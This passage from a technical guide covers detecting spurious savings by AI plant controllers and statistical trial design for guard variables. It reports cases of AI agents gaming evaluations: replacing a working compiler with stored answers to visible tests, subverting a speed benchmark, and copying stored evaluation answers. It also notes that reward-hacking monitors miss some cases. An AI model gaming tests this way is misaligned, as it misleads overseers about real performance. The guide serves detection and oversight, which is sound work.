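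A decision counted as a score increase without physical improvement if the score rose by more than it normally varies between repeats, while the true performance did not improve by more than its own tolerance. The main experiment covered 90 problems and 7,486 valid decisions:

| Feedback to the model | Neutral instruction | Instruction to put the score first |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 23.6% | 39.0% |
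| Score and residuals | 0.9% | 1.9% |

In beam shaping, the score could rise as light moved outside the intended region, because the score did not fully count stray light. In structured-light reconstruction, the model could increase the apparent coverage without gaining valid depth measurements. Such events were rarer in interferometry, where a better score more often meant a better reconstruction. The difference between the two kinds of feedback held for every language model and all 25 combinations of tolerances the researchers tried.

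In a separate comparison, the rate was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% when the researchers merged all the residuals into one number, and 2.3% when they reported each residual separately. Similarly, a plant team can log each balance error and sensor disagreement separately, or combine them into a single data-quality score that doesn't show which one changed.

All these rates come from simulations of the instruments called digital twins. The researchers then froze the procedures the models had chosen and ran them on real equipment, without returning any residuals to the models. The structured-light system had a camera and a projector, and a laser profiler with a stated accuracy of 0.5 micrometres supplied the reference. In the main configuration, the chosen procedure used an average of 60.0% of the allowed projections, compared with 95.8% for a standard sequence of patterns. The other two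 tasks used a helium-neon laser with a programmable mask and a laser interferometer. The hardware tests show that the procedures work on real instruments, but they do not show how often false progress occurs there.

The 23.6% also includes decisions that left the true performance unchanged, so it is not a rate of harm. The residuals worked so well partly because the researchers knew which physical conditions mattered in each task. Even then, 12 of the 40 interferometry runs that reached the target with full feedback under unfamiliar conditions later fell below it.

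A plant's team could feed balance errors to the controller in the same way, which would probably make false gains rarer. But the controller could then learn to make the balances close, so the team would still need to withhold a reference from the controller, as Xu and colleagues did.

### Larger counts from software

Hidden tests are easy to run in software, so software researchers can collect many more cases. These results concern AI agents that write code, and the rates do not carry over to plants.

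*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints in an appendix an earlier study that had agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each program ran by itself, but the researchers withheld a second test that measured the speed of a complete training job with the new program installed. In 73.8% of these optimizations, the program itself ran faster but the complete job did not. For a second set of tasks, on general algorithms, the figure was 46.8%.

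The study labels all of these cases reward hacking, which is too broad. A program can be faster without speeding up a job that spends most of its time on other steps, and the count also includes programs that failed in the complete job. The trend is harder to explain in these ways. In the first set, the gap between visible and real success grew from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8% after 100. A plant team could plot the difference between the headline metric and a withheld measurement after each retraining of the controller. A gap that widens with every retraining is more worrying than one present from the start.

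When the agents were asked to review their own work for such exploits after every improvement, the exploit rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the first set of tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the second.

The main *SpecBench* experiments show how selecting by the headline metric can discard a better solution. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It first produced a real one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later replaced this with a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. This is a reason to keep earlier versions of a plant's controller and compare them on the withheld measurements before deleting any.

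### The gain exceeds a physical bound

No controller can beat thermodynamics, so an efficiency beyond the theoretical limit means that something in the record is wrong. In a simple chiller, the refrigerant has to get at least as cold as the water that the chiller delivers, and at least as warm as the condenser water that leaves it. If these temperatures are $T_c$ and $T_h$ in kelvins, each kilowatt of cooling takes at least

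$$\frac{T_h - T_c}{T_c}$$

kilowatts of power. For chilled water at 45 °F (280.4 K) and condenser water at 85 °F (302.6 K), that is 0.079, or 0.28 kW per ton. A chiller that really uses 0.60 would need an enormous measurement error to get below this limit. The manufacturer's performance data give a tighter but less certain one. If they promise 0.55 kW per ton at the present load and temperatures, and the plant records 0.50, the team should find out why.

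The calculation needs the compressor's power, the water flow, the water temperatures and the operating mode. The mode matters because the compressors are off during free cooling, so the plant can legitimately go far below the limit. Stored cold can also produce an impossible figure for a few minutes, when the buildings draw on water that the chillers cooled earlier. Totalling energy and cooling over a whole day without free cooling is an easy way to test both explanations. If the result is still too good, the next step is to check the flow reading with a portable meter.

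*InferenceBench* (2026), a software benchmark, contains an extreme case. AI agents had two hours to make a language model produce text faster on one graphics processor. One agent submitted a system that apparently needed 6.4 nanoseconds per token (a word or part of a word), less time than light takes to travel two metres. The agent's files indicated that it had subverted the speed measurement without making the model faster. The benchmark's integrity review removed 11 of 180 runs for this and other violations. Most false gains in a plant would be far smaller, so a gain within every bound still needs the other tests.

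### A balance closes under the baseline controller but not under the AI

If the flow or heat balances from the previous section close under the old rules but not under the AI, a meter may be reading wrongly at the settings the AI tends to use. The team needs hourly records of the imbalance, the active controller, the load and the settings.

Frequent changes of setting can produce the same pattern even when the meters are perfectly accurate. While temperatures are changing, the water and pipes absorb or release heat, and a heat balance that omits this heat will not close. The comparison should therefore use only hours when the plant was steady.

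If the difference remains, the engineers can switch the AI off and hold the plant at the AI's typical settings for a day. Suppose the average imbalance is 3 gallons per minute under the old rules, 28 under the AI, and 27 with the AI's settings held by hand. The meter is then wrong at those settings, whichever controller is running the plant. If the third figure were close to 3, the cause would more likely be how the AI moves between settings.

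The direction of the error determines whether the AI has gained from it. A flow meter that reads too high improves the recorded energy per ton, as in the earlier example, but one that reads too low makes the AI's performance look worse than it is.

### Long-standing correlations between sensors break

In normal operation, many sensor readings change together. For example, pump power rises with flow. A false reading can break such a relationship while staying within its own limits, and principal component analysis (PCA) can detect this.

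Engineers take data from normal operation and scale each variable to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then find the few directions along which the data vary most and make these the columns of a matrix $P$. A new sample $z$ has a part that these directions reproduce, $\hat{z} = PP^{\mathsf T}z$, and a remainder. The residual statistic, also called the squared prediction error, is the squared length of the remainder:

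$$Q = \lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2.$$

A second statistic, $T^2$, measures how far the sample lies from the average along the familiar directions. Suppose flow and pump power have a correlation of 0.96, and the model keeps one direction, in which both rise together:

| Flow, pump power (standard deviations from average) | $T^2$ (99% limit 6.6) | $Q$ (99% limit 0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 4.1 | 0 |
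| 1, −1 | 0 | 2 |

The first sample just reflects a busy hour. In the second, neither reading is unusual alone, but high flow with low pump power doesn't fit the old data, and $Q$ is more than seven times its limit. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) notes that engineers usually detect faults with the residual statistic rather than $T^2$.

*OperAItor* (2026) applies both statistics to a simulated chemical process, using a model that learned from about 25 hours of normal operation. The model's 42 inputs include the controller's outputs, so the monitor can detect extra control effort as well as changes in the process. The system confirms a fault only when a statistic exceeds its limit three times in a row. Without this rule, a plant that records every five minutes and uses a 99% limit would get about three false alarms a day from each statistic.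 The system also ranks the variables by how much each contributes.

A new controller will almost certainly raise $Q$, even if its savings are real, because some correlations in the old data come from the old rules rather than from physics. For example, if the rules always started a second tower fan at a certain load, the number of fans running was correlated with the load until the AI chose differently. A leak can also break correlations, and *Multiway PCA for Early Leak Detection in a Pipeline System* uses the same statistics to look for leaks in a steam boiler.

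The team can separate these causes by looking at which variables contribute most. It can also refit the model to data from a short experiment in which engineers vary the settings independently, which removes the correlations that the old rules created. If flow and pump power readings are still inconsistent under AI control, a technician should check both instruments. A leak would keep raising $Q$ after the plant returned to the old rules.

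### Decisions that differ from those of a trusted controller

A team can compare the controller's decisions with those of a trusted policy instead of comparing sensor readings. Pan and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as a test for detectors of reward hacking. A detector ran an unknown policy and calculated at regular intervals how differently a trusted policy, which people had judged acceptable, would have acted in the same situation. A large difference counted as a warning.

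They tested three such detectors on five sets of 10 to 23 policies from the traffic and pandemic simulations. The score was the chance that a detector rated a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one set. On the motorway task in which large networks stopped merging, the two detectors that averaged the differences scored 53% and 55%. The third, which used the range of the differences, reached 71% there but only 57% on another traffic task.

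These were first attempts on small sets, but the difficulty is general. An AI controller has to act differently from the old rules to save anything, so a difference alone doesn't show harm. A plant could log what the old rules would have done in every situation the AI reaches, and the team could then investigate the largest differences first.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study of language models, found that detection of reward hacking was still unreliable. Monitors that followed a fixed procedure missed it in three of six training runs. General-purpose AI agents often noticed it but were inconsistent in identifying when it had started.

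### Settings follow the sampling schedule or gather where a sensor misreads

A controller that can predict when a sample is due may improve quality only around that time, as the air pollution study suggests people do. The team can check for this by averaging the AI's settings at each minute before and after a sample, and comparing those averages with the settings at the same times on days without a sample.

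A pattern in the controller's behavior may coincide with sampling by chance. If technicians take samples at the change of shift, for example, the load may change then too. Moving the sampling time can help identify the cause. If the pattern moves with the samples, the controller is reacting to something about them. If it stays at the old time, the load could be the cause, or the controller could have learned the clock time during training. Extra samples at unannounced times can settle whether the pattern matters by showing whether the product is worse when no sample is due.

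The controller's settings can also cluster in the range where an instrument measures poorly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulates a similar problem with a four-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. The researchers imitated a failing sensor by adding a large bonus whenever the robot moved fast and the contact forces were high. A robot trained with the bonus did worse on the original reward than one trained without it. The researchers built in the fault, so the result shows only that an optimizer can find one.

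The team can plot how many hours each controller spends at each flow or load and mark the ranges where an instrument is known to be inaccurate. There may be a good reason for the AI to operate in those ranges. For example, low flow saves pump energy. A temporary meter of another type, accurate at low flow, would show how much of the saving is real.

Clustering can also be physical. An AI that controls the air supply might cool the room with the thermostat far more than the others. It may be doing so because only that room's temperature is measured, or because that room gets the most sun. A few temperature loggers in the other rooms would show whether they are getting too warm.

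### A guard variable stays just inside its limit

Running at the limits is the weakest of the signs, because good control under constraints does the same. If warmer water always saves energy, the best permitted temperature is the highest one, and a controller that stayed well below the 45 °F limit would waste electricity. The old rules may have kept a wide margin only because nobody had tuned them.

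The *InferenceBench* run with the impossible speed also passed its accuracy check narrowly. To prevent agents from gaining speed by ruining the model, the benchmark required 95% of the original accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. The original model had answered 128 correctly, so the threshold was 121.6, and this run scored 122. Another random set of 500 questions would typically change the count by about ten, so the narrow pass proved nothing, though it looks suspicious. The run's speed revealed the problem. A plant's equivalent of this check is a product test with a fixed limit. The team should record the measured values, not only the passes, and examine any unusually large saving even if every test is passed.

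To check whether the quantity itself is at the limit or only its reading, the team can tighten the limit by 1 °F for a few days and see whether an independent thermometer also moves by 1 °F. In the earlier example of two chillers whose water has not fully mixed at the sensor, settings of 43 and 49 °F gave a reading of 44.8 °F when the mixed water was at 46 °F. The controller could meet the tighter limit by choosing 40.5 and 51.5 °F, which would lower the reading to 43.8 °F but leave the mixed water at 46 °F.

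This test would not detect a constant offset in a sensor, because both thermometers would still move by the same amount. A calibration check would detect it.

### The gain disappears after recalibration

If a saving vanishes on the day a technician corrects a sensor, it may have depended on the sensor's error, as it would have in the 2 °F case if the supply sensor was wrong. But a real saving can also vanish, because a model that learned from the old readings may choose poor settings until it adapts to the new ones. An independent electricity meter and thermometer can help the team tell which happened, provided the team compares days with similar weather and load.

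| Recorded saving after recalibration | Independent electricity meter | Independent water temperature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears | No change | No change | The error was in the headline metric |
| Disappears | Rises | Falls | The saving came from breaking the limit |
| Disappears, then returns | Rises, then falls again | No lasting change | The model had to adapt |

If the technician recorded the readings before and after the adjustment, the team can also correct the old data and recalculate the saving. In the earlier example of the faulty flow meter, the corrected result would be an increase in electricity use instead of the apparent saving.

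### A test that no honest run can pass

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how a faulty test case helped expose copying by AI agents that were reviewing commercial contracts. In one of the 47 test cases, the expected answer treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation, which no sensible analysis would do. Some runs still matched all 47 expected answers, because the agents had found stored answers from earlier evaluations and copied them. Without those files, the same system scored 68.1%, or 32 of 47.

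Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an audit. The method doesn't require knowing how an agent cheats, but an agent that deliberately failed the planted case would avoid the audit. The evidence comes from one author's field report on private systems, with mostly small test sets and one run per result.

A plant team could test its analysis by running the baseline controller for two weeks and giving the analysts data in which every second day is labelled "AI". Because the same controller runs every day, a valid analysis should find no saving beyond chance. If it does find one, the weather correction or the data handling favours the days labelled "AI". The team could test the laboratory in a similar way by adding an unannounced sample, known to be off-specification, to its normal queue. If that sample passes, the AI's good laboratory results mean little. Neither test examines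 the controller itself, but both show whether the trial's checks could have produced evidence against it.

### What to do when a sign appears

If a sign points to danger for people or equipment, the team should return to the baseline controller immediately and investigate afterwards. Otherwise, it is better to check the instruments first, while the plant still runs at the settings that produced the sign, because a meter that misreads at low flow may read correctly once the baseline controller has raised the flow. The technician should record each reading before adjusting anything. The engineers should also pause retraining, since a model that changes every day may stop producing the sign before anyone has explained it.

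If the instruments are sound, the next step is to return to the baseline controller. If the sign continues, it points to a leak, the weather, or lasting damage such as fouled tubes, which the AI may still have caused. If the sign stops, it depended on what the AI was doing. Operators can then hold the AI's typical settings by hand to see whether those settings alone bring the sign back.

The team then writes down which result would count against the controller and repeats the period of AI control with an independent channel that the controller cannot read. This channel should not share the suspected fault. Similarly, two signs that rely on the same flow meter are only one piece of evidence.

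If the independent channel confirms the saving, the sign was probably harmless, and the team can record the explanation. If it contradicts the saving because an instrument is faulty, the team has to repair the instrument and recalculate every result that relied on it. If the objective left something out, the engineers can add the missing quantity to the objective or set a limit on it. The controller will then act on its measurement, so the team has to find a new measurement to withhold from the controller.

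## Deciding from trial data whether a guard variable has worsened

Guard variables vary from day to day even when the instruments are sound, so a trial team has to tell a real worsening from ordinary variation. A result of "no significant change" does not rule out a worsening, because a short trial can miss even a large one.

Suppose AI control raises the average relative humidity in the rooms by 2 percentage points. Daily averages vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each controller runs for ten days. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $4\sqrt{2/10} \approx 1.8$ points. At a 5% false-positive rate, the measured increase must be at least 2.9 points to count as significant, which happens in 30% of such trials. In the other 70%, the team would report no significant change even though AI control had made the rooms damper. The test of the Darmstadt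 heating network lasted three days, so it produced even less data.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A *non-inferiority test* presumes that the guard variable has worsened by at least a fixed margin $d$ until the data show otherwise. If $\Delta$ is the true worsening, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: \Delta \ge d \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: \Delta < d.$$

The team adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured worsening (for a 5% one-sided error rate) and checks whether the total is below the margin. With ten days per controller and a margin of 2 points, the AI passes only if measured humidity falls by more than 0.9 points. A controller that really adds 2 points passes 5% of the time, and one that doesn't change humidity passes only 30% of the time. A trial that is too short now hurts the people who want to install the controller, who can fix the problem by running the trial longer.

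Drug regulators have used such tests for decades, usually with a stricter one-sided error rate of 2.5%. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) covers only whether a drug works. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also covers side effects, which are more like guard variables. It describes "non-inferior safety" as showing that a treatment does not increase a risk by an unacceptable amount.

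A guard variable can pass the test even though it has worsened. One of FDA's illustrations is a drug that is measurably worse than its comparator but passes because the difference is smaller than the margin. A controller that raises humidity by between 0.6 and 1.8 points would likewise pass a 2-point margin, so the team should publish the whole interval, not just whether the controller passed.

Non-inferiority tests also have a weakness that ordinary tests lack. EMA warns that a trial that is poor at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike, which raises the chance of a false pass. A humidity sensor stuck at 50% would show no difference between the controllers and almost no noise, so the AI would pass easily. In its draft, EMA describes adding a third group of patients on placebo as the ideal check, where this is ethical. In a plant, if the managers agree, engineers could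 run the old rules with slightly warmer supply water for a few days and see whether the recorded humidity changes.

### Setting the margin from harm

The margin should be the largest worsening that the people affected could accept. Suppose the building managers expect problems when a room's humidity averages more than 60%, and the dampest room averages 58% under the old rules. The margin for that room is then at most 2 percentage points, however much the readings vary.

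Setting the margin at half a standard deviation keeps the trial short, but it allows more harm when the data are noisier. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin happens to be 2 points. In a building with a standard deviation of 8, it would be 4, and the dampest room could reach 62%.

When the harm can be priced, the gain in the headline metric sets an upper limit on how much harm to allow. The FDA reasons similarly about how much worse a new drug may be than an established treatment. That margin can never exceed the established treatment's whole benefit, and it is usually smaller because doctors want to preserve part of that benefit. If AI control saves \$90 of energy a day and each extra chiller start causes \$15 of wear, six extra starts a day cancel the saving. An owner who wants to keep two-thirds of the saving can allow \$30 of wear a day, or two extra starts.

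That \$30 has to cover all the guard variables together. If ten guards each had a margin worth \$9 a day, all ten could pass while the plant lost up to \$90 a day and the saving disappeared.

The team also has to set the margins before it sees any trial data, because otherwise it can always choose a margin that the controller meets.

### Alternating days and what they can't show

Switching a whole system back and forth between two treatments is called a *switchback*. Agricultural researchers used it around 1940 to compare diets for dairy cows. The three-month chiller trials, which alternated between controllers daily, were also switchbacks. Luo and colleagues dropped the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not be counted as the other's. They compared the remaining hours within bands of outdoor temperature and cooling load, and weighted each band's difference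 by the time spent in that band.

Neighbouring days tend to have similar weather, and strict daily alternation gives each controller every weekday once a fortnight because a week has an odd number of days. The same analysis works for a guard variable, except that the load bands can hide harm. The plant calculates load from the heat that the chilled water picks up, which depends partly on the controller. If the buildings need 500 tons of cooling and the AI delivers 450, the analysis puts those hours in the 450-ton band and compares them with baseline hours in which the buildings needed only 450. Bands based on conditions the controller can't influence, such as outdoor temperature, outdoor humidity and day of the week, are safer for guard variables.

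Daily alternation suits guards that respond and recover within an hour or two, such as fan energy, tower noise and supply water temperature. For slower ones, the handover blurs the difference. Suppose a guard moves towards its new level at a rate proportional to the remaining distance, and let its response time $\tau$ be the time it takes to cover 63% of the way. If each controller runs for a time $T$ and the team drops the first part $b$ of each run, the trial measures this share of the full difference:

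$$1 - \frac{2\tau\left(e^{-b/\tau} - e^{-T/\tau}\right)}{(T-b)\left(1 + e^{-T/\tau}\right)}.$$

| Response time of the guard | Alternating days, 2 hours dropped | Alternating weeks, 2 days dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 100% |
| 6 hours | 63% | 100% |
| 1 day | 12% | 95% |
| 1 week | 1% | 21% |

If moisture in carpets and walls makes a room's humidity respond over about a day, daily alternation would shrink a 10-point increase to a measured difference of 1.2 points, and the AI could pass a 2-point margin. Adding more alternating days would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

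Alternation can't separate the two controllers' effects on fouling and wear, and the bacteria in a wastewater tank may take weeks to adapt. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) proves that if all the data are kept, the error shrinks at best with the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error takes a trial eight times as long. Dropping the data from a suitable period after each switch reduces this to about four times. But the theory has the same limit as alternation in practice, because the proof requires the influence of the system's past to fade at a steady rate. The paper notes that this excludes effects that accumulate or persist.

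Hu and Wager also point out that a switchback measures the effect under the conditions of the trial, so a December result may not hold in July. The chiller trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so a humidity result from them would be weak evidence about the hottest and dampest weeks of summer.

Teams often won't know a guard's response time beforehand. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of specially designed switchbacks to find out how long effects carry over. In a plant, a simpler start is to change one setting, hold it for a week and see how long the guard takes to settle.

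### How many days a verdict needs

If days are independent, the number of days per controller is

$$n = \frac{2 s^2 (z_a + z_b)^2}{d^2}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the daily values after any correction for weather, and $d$ is the margin. The values $z_a$ and $z_b$ come from the normal distribution and depend on the chance of passing a controller whose harm equals the margin and the chance of failing a harmless one (the miss rate).

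In the humidity example, the margin of 2 points is half of the standard deviation. With a 5% error rate, $z_a = 1.645$, and with a 20% miss rate (80% power), $z_b = 0.842$. Then

$$n = \frac{2 \times 4^2 \times 2.487^2}{2^2} \approx 49.5,$$

or 50 days per controller. The regulators' 2.5% error rate would raise this to 63. Three months of alternation give about 45 days each, so a trial as long as the chiller trials would fall just short for a single guard with this margin.

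The margin matters most because the formula squares it. If the standard deviation were 8 points and the margin stayed at 2, the trial would need 198 days per controller.

### When neighbouring days resemble each other

A damp day often follows another damp day, so the errors on neighbouring days are correlated. If both days run under the same controller, their errors add, and the variance of the sum is $2s^2(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. A positive correlation therefore makes the comparison between controllers less precise. It makes the comparison more precise if the two days run under different controllers, because the shared part of the error cancels and the variance of the difference is $2s^2(1-\rho)$.

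The table shows roughly how many days the trial in the 50-day example needs if the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5 and halves with each further day of separation.

| Schedule | Days per controller |
|---|---|
| One long run of each controller | 150 |
| Alternating weeks | 93 |
| Formula for independent days | 50 |
| Pairs of days, in random order within each pair | 25 |
| Strict daily alternation | 17 |

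These gains require an analysis that accounts for the correlation, for example by using differences between neighbouring days. Random order needs more days than strict alternation, but it protects against anything else in the plant that follows a two-day cycle.

Frequent switching gives precise results, but guard variables that respond slowly need long runs between switches. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found the same conflict for switching within a day, with ride-hailing as its main example. More frequent switching usually improved precision when carryover was small and errors were positively correlated, but switching less often was better when carryover was strong. For a guard variable that takes a day to respond, alternating controllers weekly and dropping two days of data from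 each week would take about 21 weeks per controller, or nearly ten months in total, under the correlation assumed here.

### Ten guards and one decision

Testing many things usually calls for a stricter standard for each, because every test is another chance of a false positive. For non-inferiority guards this is unnecessary, as Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, show. They work at the music streaming company Spotify, which tests product changes on its users. Its rule is to release a change only if

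- at least one metric that the change should improve is significantly better;
- every guard metric passes its non-inferiority test;
- no metric is significantly worse;
- no check on the quality of the experiment fails.

A change that harms one guard metric by its full margin passes that guard's test at most 5% of the time. A change must pass every guard's test to be released, so adding nine more tests can only make its release less likely. The 5% error rate therefore needs no correction for the number of guards.

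The miss rate needs adjusting for the number of guards, because a harmless change has to pass every guard's test. If ten independent guards each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. The remedy is to divide the permitted miss rate by the number of guards plus one for the headline measure. For ten guards, each test gets a miss rate of $0.2/11 = 1.8\%$, which raises $z_b$ to 2.09 and lengthens the trial from 50 days to 112.

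In simulations with five success metrics and five guards, all independent, a truly good change passed the full rule 26% of the time without correction. It passed 32% of the time with the usual correction, which only tightens the false-positive rate, and 86% of the time with the corrected design. The corrected design's pass rate rose to 95% when all the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, so 112 days may be more than a plant with related guards needs.

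The last two conditions of the rule also cause some misses. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a shorter account of the same work, calls this effect negligible if the two conditions have a combined false-alarm rate of about 1%. In the example, the two conditions would raise the 112 days to 113.

A single plant violates some of the assumptions behind these results. Schultzberg and colleagues assume that every individual test is valid and has exactly its stated error rates. That is plausible when a company assigns users at random to two groups, but a plant is one unit observed over time, with correlated days and effects that carry over from one period to the next. The AI in the chiller trials also retrained every day, so the controller changed slightly during a trial. The 5% covers only errors due to chance. If five guards depend on the same faulty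 thermometer, it can make all five pass wrongly.

The third condition also fits plants poorly. An AI controller that trades one quantity against another will probably make something slightly worse, and in a long enough trial even a trivial worsening will be statistically significant. Plant teams could apply that condition only to guards without a margin and judge the others by their margins.

### Alarms for fast harm

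Nobody should wait 112 days to learn that a room is overheating. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) is a standard way to catch a persistent shift early. Let $x_t$ be how far a reading is above its expected value for the weather, in standard deviations. The team updates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5)$$

after each reading and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 4. Small deviations cancel out, and repeated ones build up:

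| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_t$ | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

The alarm comes at the seventh reading, although no single reading is two standard deviations high. If readings are independent and normally distributed, this chart detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 8 readings on average and gives a false alarm about once in 340 readings. Harm that develops within hours requires at least hourly readings. These are usually correlated, which makes false alarms more frequent, so the team should first try the chart on old data.

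The number of guards does matter for false positives here, because any one alarm interrupts the trial. Ten independent charts would give a false alarm about every 34 readings. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 lengthens that interval to about 94 readings and delays detection by only two readings.

A chart that has raised no alarm is no evidence of safety, for the same reason that "no significant change" isn't. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues checked for deterioration ten times during data collection but ran the non-inferiority tests only once, at the end. A plant trial could do the same, since stopping early because of harm cannot help a bad controller pass. The non-inferiority tests wait until the end because stopping at the first favourable result can let a bad controller through.

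### Sparse laboratory results

One laboratory sample a week gives six or seven results per controller in three months. By the formula, these results could rule out only a worsening of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, and the true figure is somewhat higher with so few samples. Abitbol and colleagues were able to use water samples taken up to ten days apart because they had data from well over a hundred plants.

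A single plant can sample more often, or analyse several samples from the same day. Suppose quality varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 units, and sampling and laboratory error has a standard deviation of 3. A single sample then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$, and the average of two samples from the same day has one of $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2/2} \approx 4.5$. With a margin of 2.5 units, taking the second sample reduces the days required per controller from 50 to 41 but raises the number of analyses from 50 to 82. Two samples a day make sense if trial days are expensive relative to laboratory analyses.

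### Following slow effects after the trial

Fouling and wear build up slowly, so the comparison has to run long enough to capture them. Luo and colleagues note that a chiller's efficiency jumps as soon as someone cleans its heat exchanger, so cleaning gives every season the same starting point. The team can clean the tubes, run the AI for a whole season, and compare the loss of efficiency with that of earlier seasons under the old rules.

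In an invented plant, chillers lost an average of 3% of their efficiency in each of the last five seasons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If they also lose 3% in the first AI season, the extra loss due to the AI could still be as high as

$$2.13 \times 0.8 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.9\ \text{points},$$

where 2.13 replaces 1.645 because five seasons are so few. This would be useless for detecting a small effect. But a loss that builds up steadily to 1.9 points averages about 1 point over the season, roughly a tenth of a 9% energy saving. One season could therefore be enough to show that fouling doesn't cancel the benefit. The comparison depends on similar weather and water treatment in all six seasons.

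Owners who keep the AI after a successful trial usually lose the baseline for later comparisons. They can avoid this by running the old rules on one day in ten. After a year, this gives about 36 baseline days and 329 AI days, enough to rule out a worsening of 0.44 standard deviations in a single guard variable, compared with 0.52 after three months of alternation. The data also cover every season, though the owner gives up a tenth of the saving. For guard variables that need days to recover, running the old rules one week in ten would be better.

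### More guards or a longer trial

Adding guards lengthens a trial less than one might expect. With margins of half a standard deviation and the miss rate split equally, the formula for independent days gives:

| Number of guards | Days per controller |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69 |
| 5 | 97 |
| 10 | 112 |
| 20 | 128 |

Going from 10 guards to 20 adds 16 days per controller. Halving the margins for 10 guards raises the requirement from 112 days to about 450. If a better weather correction halves the standard deviation and the margins stay the same, 28 days are enough. Every guard must pass, so the one with the smallest margin relative to its noise determines the length of the trial and is the best one to buy a better instrument for.

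If the trial length is fixed at three months, the number of guards matters more. A non-inferiority test with a margin of half a standard deviation has 77% power for each guard, so a harmless controller would pass all ten tests on ten independent guards only 7% of the time. The team could require non-inferiority only for the two or three guards where harm could be most serious, and use only alarms for the others.

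Schultzberg and colleagues observe that experimenters hesitate to include some guard metrics because testing them would take too much data. If those metrics influence the decision anyway, leaving them out of the plan only makes the risk harder to control. A plant team that can't collect enough data to test a guard properly should still measure it, report the interval, and state that the trial did not show it to be safe.
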